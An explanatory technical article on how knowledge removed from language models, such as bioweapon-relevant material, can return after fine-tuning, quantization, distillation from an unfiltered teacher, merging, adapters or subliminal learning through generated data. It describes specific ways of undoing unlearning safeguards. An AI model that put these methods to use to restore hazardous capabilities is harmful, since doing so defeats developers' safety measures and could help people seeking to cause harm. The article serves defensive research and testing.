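# How removed knowledge returns to AI models through distillation, merging and adapter reuse

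## Removal, suppression and the steps that follow

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model trained on a broad sample of the internet learns grammar, case law and chemistry, but also material its developer may not want it to have, such as methods for making a pathogen more transmissible. Removal is any step meant to leave a model without specified knowledge of this kind. Developers can either filter the material out of the training data or use unlearning, which changes an already trained model until it no longer has the knowledge, or at least no longer shows it.

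After removing knowledge from a model, developers usually train it further, compress it, merge it with other models or adapt it to particular jobs. Some of these steps can bring the knowledge back even though nobody uses the removed documents again.

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering is laborious because a training corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for text on biological threats. The first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a keyword list. More than 90 per cent of documents are not flagged and stay in the corpus. A small classifier then judges the flagged documents, using less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of those in the main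 training phase.

A filter can also work on parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual medical tokens, the word pieces a model reads, and kept the text around them. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous field because models of the size they could train know too little about real hazards to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford note that most frontier laboratories use some basic filtering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers who had mentioned filtering by 2025 gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much, or how well it had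 worked.

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and each L on the right measures how badly the model predicts the examples in that set. The minus sign drives the model to get worse on the forget set, while the other term holds its remaining abilities in place. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activations and pushes them towards a random direction whenever the model reads a forget example.

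The choice of forget set, the data selected for unlearning, matters more than most evaluations reflect. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that this choice determines both what the model can unlearn and what else the procedure damages. They also point out that a person who wants a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus support that behaviour.

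To remove hazardous knowledge and test the result, researchers usually take both the forget set and the test from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing questions on actual weapons would help people seeking to cause harm.

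Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to assist misuse, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The multiple-choice format can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer in the biology part scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they kept only questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. A larger problem is that a low score describes only what the model outputs.

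### Suppression and the relearning test

A model may score at chance either because the knowledge is gone or because the weights still hold it and unlearning has only kept it from reaching the output. The second case is called suppression, and a little further training is enough to undo it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that knowledge can appear to be removed when it is only suppressed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second, which they call the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result with arithmetic, where multiplication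 and division were the skills to forget. Since the models' outputs had nearly matched before fine-tuning, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something in its weights that the outputs did not reveal.

The last stage of that experiment is a relearning test, in which the tester briefly trains the model on the removed material and measures how fast the knowledge comes back. A high final score after unlimited retraining is not evidence that knowledge remained, because any capable model can learn the material with enough training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), an evaluation suite for models that handle images as well as text, specifies that the tester should train on one part of the material and ask questions about another, fix the number of examples and training steps in advance, and apply the same limits to a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model consistently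 learns faster than that model, this is evidence that some of the knowledge remained.

Researchers who examine the models' internals reach much the same conclusion. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate unlearning methods leave recoverable representations in the intermediate layers, even when unlearning appears successful from the outputs. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered half of the unlearned facts in one model and most of them in another without retraining, by adding one fixed direction to the activations while the model was running.

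### How little it takes

Unlearning has not become much more robust to direct attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning on WMDP's biology material, and none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), 60 samples from the forget set were enough to lower a standard method's forgetting score to 0.37. A newer defence kept a score of 0.64 under the same attack, which is some progress, but 60 samples is a very small attack.

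Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned material even when the training text doesn't contain it, so a developer may restore it without meaning to. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier cases. One team made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then recovered the passage by fine-tuning the model on generic descriptions of the characters. Another team reversed the unlearning of business questions by training on other subjects, including chemistry.

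Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more than closeness of topic, which looks like the natural explanation for the Harry Potter case. They took a model trained on the biographies of invented authors, unlearned ten of the authors, and tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of harmless text. Other facts about the same ten people did little. Questions about different people's names, worded the same way, worked far better, and in one setting restored the unlearned names after a handful of updates, while the on-topic text never did. They also reran the benchmark experiments that had pointed to topic, in which training sets of different sizes had given the model different numbers of updates. When each set was given the same number of updates, most of the advantage of topical text disappeared, and on the Harry Potter material even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about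 as well. Sentence form may matter less for a long laboratory procedure than for names, which are short strings in a fixed template. Still, a developer who screens later training data only by subject is checking the wrong property, or at best one of the two that matter.

Compression can restore removed knowledge without any further training. Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it takes fewer resources to run. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can cancel unlearning. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the developer rounds them to 4 bits, the permitted values are 0.125 apart. An unlearning edit that moves a weight by 0.01 will carry it across a rounding boundary only about one time in twelve. Otherwise, the weight rounds to the same value it would have had without unlearning.

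Papers disagree on how much removed knowledge returns after compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues of up to 83 per cent recovery after 4-bit compression, but reports gaps of only 0.06 to 0.07 in its own experiments. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits with its unlearning method. Recovery after compression therefore depends heavily on how large the edits are, and a developer can test for it with few resources.

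Filtered models fare better, as expected, because they never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful inputs, but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on roughly 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

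In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less reassuring result. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in. They measured how many tokens of medical papers a model of about a billion parameters needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. After filtering alone, the model needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU raised that to only 0.15 million. Interleaving ordinary pretraining with steps that deliberately worsen the model on medical documents raised it to 2.09 million.

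The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicts medical prose, which a model can probably learn to do in part by picking up vocabulary and style.

### Return from inside and return from outside

Training a model on Wikipedia text or rounding its weights adds no knowledge of pathogens. If the removed knowledge reappears after either step, some of it was still in the weights.

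Knowledge can also return from outside, when a later step imports it from a model that still has it. Even a perfect removal, which prevents return from inside the model, does not prevent this. The oracle in the experiment by Lee and colleagues shows this most clearly. It had never seen Korean, so it had no leftover knowledge to revive, but it still learned Korean once someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar without any training, as their filtered models answered questions on biological threats well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

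In practice, a later step can both import knowledge and revive a residue of what was suppressed. A small amount of imported knowledge might teach very little to a model that never had it, yet be enough to revive the residue in a suppressed model. The control from the relearning test can separate the two effects, at least in principle, by applying the same later step to a model that never had the knowledge. Any knowledge that appears in this control model came from outside, and any surplus in the unlearned model suggests a residue. This control is expensive for a large model because it requires training a second model from scratch on filtered data.

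A relearning test examines one set of weights at one moment. If it finds no trace of the removed knowledge, that is good evidence that the knowledge is gone from those weights, but it doesn't show whether distillation from a teacher model, a merge or an adapter will later add it back.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model and decides to remove its knowledge of how to enhance pathogens. The weights just before the removal are θ_old, and the weights just after it are θ_clean. Their difference,

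δ = θ_clean − θ_old

is the removal itself, written as a list of numbers, one for each weight. (*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) defines the unlearning update in the same way.) Anyone who holds θ_clean and δ can subtract one from the other and has θ_old again.

The cleaned model scores near chance on the biology part of WMDP, keeps its general abilities, and, in a relearning test, recovers the removed material no faster than a model that never saw it. Over the following months, four things happen to it, each for an ordinary reason.

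- The model has lost some skill at programming, so the developer runs a distillation round, which trains it to imitate another model. The teacher is an older in-house model that never went through the removal.
- The developer adds a batch of generated training data, questions and answers that θ_old wrote before the removal, from which someone has taken out everything on biology.
- A team has meanwhile been improving a copy of θ_old at mathematics. The developer merges the two, averaging that copy's weights with those of the cleaned model.
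- A customer needs reports in a fixed format. An adapter for this already exists, a small set of added weights that a colleague trained on θ_old, and the developer attaches it to the cleaned model.

None of the four steps uses the removed documents, but each connects the cleaned model to one that still has the knowledge. Whether the knowledge transfers is an empirical question, and the answer differs for each step.

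The example also assumes that θ_old still exists, which is realistic. Li and colleagues recommend that developers who unlearn dual-use knowledge serve the cleaned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as virologists and security professionals. Following that advice means keeping both sets of weights in service.

The later steps of merging and distillation are also ordinary. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model with 111 billion parameters, describes two rounds of merging. Cohere first trained six expert models from a common starting point, for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, languages and long documents, and merged them into one. It then used reinforcement learning to train six more experts from the merged model, and merged those as well. The training data included synthetic datasets that Cohere had generated internally. Lee and colleagues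 call distillation standard practice in many contexts, with lower running costs as one common motive. They also found that distilling a model after unlearning makes the removal harder to undo. There is less evidence that large developers routinely reuse old adapters.

In a recipe like Cohere's, the stage at which a developer removes knowledge matters a good deal. If the developer applies unlearning to the merged model, all six later experts start from the cleaned weights. But if the developer applies it only to the safety expert, the next merge averages that expert with five others that still have the knowledge.

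## Distilling from a teacher that still has the knowledge

The running example begins with a distillation round, in which the cleaned model relearns programming from an older model that still has the removed knowledge of pathogens. Whether that knowledge comes back with the programming depends partly on the form of distillation, because some forms give the student more information about the teacher than others do.

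### How a student copies a teacher

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes answers to a list of prompts, and the student trains on them like any other text. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy

L_seq = −Σ_t ln p_S(y_t)

where y_t is the token at position t of the teacher's text and p_S(y_t) is the probability the student gave that token after reading everything before it.

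In logit distillation, the student also receives the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The text can come from the teacher or from an ordinary corpus. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_logit = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) ln[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for v at that position.

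In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities grade it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, use the reverse KL divergence for this, in which the two models change places:

L_on = Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v) ln[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains why developers train a student on text it writes itself. A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so an early mistake can take it further and further from anything it saw in training. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

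A teacher's full set of probabilities gives the student more information than a single sampled word does. Suppose the text so far is "To thicken the sauce, add". The teacher gives flour the highest probability, but it has also learned about cornstarch and arrowroot. The student has learned about flour but hardly anything about the other two. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that one training step changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own probability.

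| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change if the teacher writes "flour" | Change if the student sees all the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| cornstarch | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| arrowroot | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| anything else | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.27 |

Training on the sampled word makes the student slightly less likely to suggest arrowroot, when it should become more likely. Over many samples this evens out, because the teacher writes "arrowroot" about once in every 12 or 13 attempts. But if someone deletes every document that contains the word, nothing corrects the error. With logit distillation, the student can learn that arrowroot thickens a sauce from text that doesn't contain the word.

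The two KL losses also emphasise different errors. If "anything else" counts as one word, the forward KL in this example is 0.44, which comes from the cornstarch and arrowroot that the student is missing. The reverse KL is 0.64, which comes from the 0.29 that the student gives to words that are unlikely under the teacher. On-policy distillation is therefore better at stopping a student from generating what its teacher would be unlikely to generate than at teaching it something rare. Shang and colleagues also compare the models only on the student's most probable tokens, and a word at 0.01 could easily fall outside that list.

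Even tiny probabilities can carry information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a classifier assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 the chances are reversed. To give such differences more weight, they divide the model's raw scores (logits) by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 20, which they used for digits, a class that was a million times less probable than the top class becomes about half as probable as the top class.

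### Why the student's starting weights matter

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to match an English-only oracle, and it then relearned Korean quickly. They also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same oracle. In the relearning test, which used about 8 million tokens of Korean and ten different learning rates, this second student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. After the initial training, the two students had nearly the same outputs, but only the bilingual one had started from weights that could already process Korean.

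The update rule in the table may explain this. The change is proportional to the gap between the two models' probabilities, so it falls to zero once the outputs match. Training then stops altering whatever else the weights contain.

Both students were distilled on text that was half Korean. The randomly initialised student still learned almost no Korean, because its targets came from an oracle with no Korean ability. What it learned depended much more on the teacher's probabilities than on the subject of the text.

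These models were small, with 100 million parameters for language and 300 million for arithmetic. Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle, which a real developer would not have, with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads examples it should forget. In each case, a randomly initialised student relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor. That teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of the problems it should have forgotten, compared with 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher, and had lost more of its ability to add and subtract.

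Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β scales them, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the result is a fresh random model. The damaged copy then trains on the undamaged model's outputs until it reaches 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retained skills or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage makes the removal more robust but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only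 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

UNDO did less well in the more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and measured relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The removed knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone. But scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability. These results used α = 0.25. With α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, MMLU fell from 0.55 to 0.25, the score expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, since they were limited to 300 million tokens and Google had trained the model on 2 trillion. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the full result on a model of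 useful size.

About 29 per cent of the repair text was instructions and answers written by Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models that had not gone through the removal. This probably did little harm, because the training targets came from the cleaned teacher's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text would have used those models' own words as the targets.

### The same channel in the other direction

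If the teacher's probabilities largely determine what the student learns, a teacher that still has the removed knowledge should be able to pass it on. This is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have trained a language model on filtered data, distilled it from an unfiltered teacher and then tested it on the subject that was filtered out.

A student trained on a teacher's text about pathogens will almost certainly learn about pathogens, because models learn from text. It is uncertain whether the student would learn about them when the text is about programming, as in the running example.

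The closest evidence from language models concerns a desirable property, safety. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as the teacher. Its developers had rewritten harmful web pages as safe explanations or refusals before training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on them. The students had trained on ordinary data. After on-policy distillation, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned one student on school mathematics, which tends to weaken a model's safeguards. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had received only conventional safety training. The student had therefore acquired a property that came from the teacher's pretraining. The property also passed to larger students from a different model family, so a small old model is not necessarily a harmless teacher. However, the distillation prompts came from the same safety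 corpora SafeLM had trained on, so the experiment does not show transfer through unrelated text.

The evidence on students that never see the subject comes from image classifiers. Hinton and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and distilled it into a smaller one, leaving every 3 out of the distillation images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its mistakes came from its bias for "3", a single number that sets how readily it gives that answer. The bias was far too low because no distillation image was a 3. After the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had given the student enough information about threes. When the student saw only 7s and 8s during distillation, it got about half of all test digits right at first, and nearly 87 per cent after a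 similar correction.

The score was low at first and high after a trivial adjustment, which resembles suppression. If removed knowledge returned to a language model in this form, a question-and-answer test might understate how much had returned.

In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied students that learn from one teacher after another. They divided photographs into domains with the same 20 broad classes but different kinds of object within each class. One teacher had learned domains 0 and 1. A student that copied it using only images from domain 0 scored 37.80 per cent on domain 1. Adding images from domain 4, which neither the teacher nor the student had trained on before, raised that score to 77.15 per cent. Their explanation is that a teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar images exposes general knowledge that its confident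 answers do not.

The effect varied greatly with the added images. At the end of training, the plain KL method averaged 61.94 per cent across the teachers' four domains without added images, 71.36 with related photographs, 67.02 with pictures of birds and 59.78 with handwritten digits. On a larger and more varied collection of drawings and photographs, the gain was under half a percentage point. The acquired knowledge also faded as the student learned from later teachers. Michel and colleagues warn that distillation may put undesired knowledge into a student in this way, and leave language models to future work.

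These findings may not apply to knowledge about pathogens. A digit classifier has to divide its probability among ten possible answers, even when the picture shows something else. A laboratory procedure is a long chain of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it, and distilling on a page of Python gives few opportunities for any of it to leak. Short facts and associations seem more likely to leak than procedures.

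Mansurov and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberate version of this route, which they call data laundering. They train a teacher on a benchmark's questions, then train a student on the teacher's outputs for a different dataset. The student's benchmark score can rise even though its training data does not include the test questions. The student gains knowledge of how to score on one test, which is narrower than knowledge of a field of science.

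Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, are more sceptical about distillation in general. They trained over 4,000 models and compared each distilled student with controls, including one whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. That control often improved accuracy more than a real teacher did. Students sometimes came to resemble their teachers, but often only slightly, and where the resemblance was substantial, it was strongest on the teacher's mistakes. In the basic set-up, though, the student also trained on the correct labels, so it had little left to learn from a teacher, whereas a student missing a whole subject has more to gain.

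### Restoring a lost skill from an older model

Using an older model to repair a newer one is a normal procedure. Thinking Machines Lab's documentation describes fine-tuning a model on a company's internal documents and then running on-policy distillation on a public set of general instructions. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of how well it follows instructions, recovered within about 100 steps. The teacher in the supplied command is Qwen3.5-9B, the finished version of the base model the student started from. It can follow instructions because it never went through the extra fine-tuning. For the same reason, θ_old would be an attractive teacher of programming, but it would still have the removed biology knowledge.

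A teacher model follows instructions in almost every answer, so a student can learn to do the same from almost any prompt. Specialised knowledge appears in far fewer answers. The result is therefore evidence that distillation can restore lost behaviour within a short run, but not that it would also restore lost facts.

Distillation can bring back facts that unlearning did not fully remove from the student. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn memorised news articles and noticed that it had become worse at answering questions. To repair it, they fine-tuned it on 300,000 general instructions and answers that another language model had written, which is a form of sequence distillation. The model's MMLU score recovered, but its memory of the articles also returned. The instruction data were unlikely to contain those articles,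 so the researchers concluded that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Without checking the data, a developer might well have assumed that the knowledge came from the teacher.

Exact wording passes less readily from teacher to student. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorise much less training text than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and that the text they do memorise is mostly easy to memorise. Sequence distillation carried over slightly more of the teacher's memorised text than logit distillation. These results are somewhat reassuring for developers worried about copyrighted passages, but less so for those worried about hazardous biological knowledge, because a student can learn a method without memorising the sentences that described it.

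The problem is smaller when the teacher and student are both trained from the same filtered model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data, training a dedicated safety teacher from the resulting checkpoint, and then using on-policy distillation to combine its abilities with those of a second teacher that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The safety teacher could have acquired what the filter kept out only from its later training. Beam's filter targeted sexual content and personal data rather than hazardous science, but the same order of steps would suit either.

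### The pre-removal model as a reference

A developer may also distil from θ_old without calling it distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward r for each, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. Left alone, it may drift into odd text that happens to earn high rewards. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and the training maximises

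average reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence on text the model has written, which is also the loss in on-policy distillation. LMSYS (2026) made the connection explicit in a test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: it set the task reward to zero and trained only on the reverse KL between the student and another model, and described this as pure distillation.

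The reference is normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. If that is θ_clean, the penalty helps to preserve the removal. If it is θ_old, perhaps because someone reused an earlier configuration file, the penalty also trains the cleaned model to imitate the pre-removal model a little with each answer. Suppose the cleaned model gives a certain token a probability of 0.25, and θ_old gives it 0.90. When the cleaned model writes that token, the penalty is β ln(0.25/0.90), or about −1.28β, which acts as a bonus because it is negative. If θ_old gave the token only 0.02, the penalty would be about 2.53β.

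The mathematics also shows where this would end. The best possible solution to the objective above gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the total equal to one. If every answer to some biology prompt earns the same reward, the exponential cancels and π* equals π_ref. With θ_old as the reference, the solution for that prompt is to answer exactly as θ_old would. Real training stops long before this point, β is usually small, and the prompts may be all mathematics and code. How much removed knowledge would return in a typical run is an open empirical question, and it would not be expensive to test.

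Unlearning methods deliberately use the pre-removal model in the same way. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) keeps the model's probabilities close to their old values on every retain example to preserve its general abilities. Lee and colleagues did the same in their version of MaxEnt for the WMDP tests. Using the old model only on the retain set limits what it can teach, but the retain set can be close to the hazardous subject. Half of Lee and colleagues' retain set consisted of questions and answers drawn from WMDP's own retain documents, which for the biology test are about biology.

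### Whether filtering the prompts is enough

If a distillation round is about programming, a developer can filter any biology out of the prompts. In sequence distillation, the developer can also read and filter the teacher's answers, and the student learns only from the tokens that remain. This is a fairly good safeguard, because a working filter removes any text that explicitly states the removed knowledge.

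Filtering the training data is a weaker safeguard in logit distillation. Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, trained a teacher on handwritten digits and then trained a student only on the teacher's responses to pictures of clothing. A filter for digits would have removed nothing from the student's training set, yet the student recognised 96.2 per cent of the test digits, compared with the teacher's 99.5 per cent. The result depended on the two networks having a similar design. A student of a simpler type scored 68.60 per cent after learning from the same teacher.

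That seems to contradict Michel and colleagues, who found that handwritten digits did not help a student model learn to recognize photographs. The tasks were not equally hard, and a picture of a shoe may contain more of the curves and edges needed to recognize digits than a digit contains of the features needed to recognize photographs. The two studies don't establish a simple rule for how unrelated the prompts have to be.

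In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so a harmless prompt can lead to an answer on another subject. Screening only the prompts misses this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gave a teacher a preference for an animal and filtered both the prompts and, at every training step, the student's continuations. A judge model found the animal in 0.29 per cent of continuations from these students, compared with 0.09 per cent when the teacher had no such preference. The share is small, but it rises as the student picks up the preference. Traits can also pass through generated data that has no apparent connection to them, which is called subliminal learning.

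In the running example, a prompt filter probably keeps most of the detailed procedures from reaching the cleaned model, whatever the form of distillation. It is much less certain to block fragments, and these may be enough to revive leftover knowledge in a model where that knowledge was only suppressed. A developer who wants the programming ability without that risk can distil only from text the teacher writes, and filter that text before training on it.

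### What trace distillation leaves

Sequence distillation leaves the most evidence because it produces a dataset that someone can search, provided the developer keeps it and records which model wrote it. Logit distillation may leave only a file of probabilities. The shrink-and-heal method, for instance, stores the 64 most probable tokens at each position once, after which θ_old no longer needs to be in memory. Someone who later checks which models were used in training would not find θ_old among them.

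On-policy distillation need not leave any fixed training text, since the student writes new text at every step. The prompts contain no clue to the teacher's identity, but the command that starts the run does name it. The command supplied by Thinking Machines Lab has separate fields for the teacher, the student's starting checkpoint and the prompts. This configuration is therefore enough to identify the teacher, but only for someone inside the company, and only if nobody has deleted it. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) goes further by tracking which teachers supplied the targets for each part of the student's data, so that a later removal from a teacher requires only partial retraining of the student.

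An outsider has to work from the student's behaviour, perhaps with the measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues used to compare two models. These were the models' full sets of probabilities, the order in which each ranked the possible answers, and the share of inputs on which their top answers differed. The researchers found the strongest resemblance where the teacher was wrong, so shared mistakes should be a better sign of distillation than shared correct answers, which any two competent models will have.

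Such a test would miss many students because the resemblance was often marginal. It would also wrongly identify some models as students, since models trained on the same flawed text make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. These false positives are a serious problem for θ_old and θ_clean, which are versions of one model and agree on most things before any distillation. The only fair comparison is with a copy of θ_clean that went through the same later training with a different teacher or none. Mason-Williams and colleagues used controls like this to study how distillation works, not to identify unknown teachers, so their results do not provide a false positive rate.

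Even a perfect detector would show only that the student had learned from θ_old, not what it had learned. To find out what it learned, the developer has to repeat the knowledge test and the relearning test on the student after the distillation round and compare the results with those from before the round.

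## How generated data passes on traits it never mentions

The developer in the running example also trains the cleaned model on questions and answers that θ_old generated before the removal, with everything on biology filtered out. This filtering may not be enough, because in subliminal learning a student acquires a trait that the teacher's text never mentions. Nearly all the evidence concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so it doesn't settle whether generated text can pass on skills and facts in the same way.

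### The number experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026). Later papers use much the same design. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues gave a model a system prompt (an instruction placed before every request) saying that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the cat instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, they asked the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

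When the preference was for wolves and the model kept its default system prompt, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent at the best setting. The usual control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and when the generated data was code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model, so later researchers have mostly worked with small open models.

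A student sometimes acquires the topic of its teacher's preference but hardly any of the attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers, and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. With the colour crimson, the attitude did carry over: students named it as a favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher was told to love it, and in 3 per cent when the teacher was told to hate it.

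A related trait may also gain more than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured the proportional increase in a student's probability for each of 30 traits. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, compared with about 97 per cent (29 in 30) expected by chance. The transfer is therefore still fairly specific, but a test that measures only the teacher's own trait can miss the transfer to others.

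### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher's and student's starting weights. Their argument is easiest to follow when the teacher acquired its preference through training, which changed its weights.

Let θ_0 be the weights that both models start from. The teacher takes one small training step towards naming cats, which moves its weights to θ_0 + εu, where u is the direction that reduces its loss on the cat questions fastest and ε is the step size.

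Changing the weights also changes the teacher's outputs on every other input, including a number prompt x. The outputs on x change by about εJu, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight.

The student starts from θ_0 and trains to match the teacher's outputs on x, so the gap it has to close is εJu. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves its weights by

Δθ_S = ηε JᵀJu

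The dot product of this movement with u shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

u · Δθ_S = ηε ‖Ju‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and it moves partly in that direction unless the teacher's change made no difference to the outputs on x. Since u is the direction that reduces the loss on the cat questions, the student's loss on those questions also falls, even though it trained only on numbers.

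A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Its score for a certain number is a + b, and its score for "cat" is a. The teacher raises a to 0.1 to favour cats, which also raises its number score to 0.1. The student starts from the same weights and is trained to match only the number score. Gradient descent raises both its weights to 0.05, so its score for "cat" rises to 0.05, half the teacher's. A second student, whose number score is b − a, matches the teacher by raising b to 0.05 and lowering a to −0.05, so its score for "cat" falls to −0.05. Without a shared starting point, the student's score for "cat" can rise or fall.

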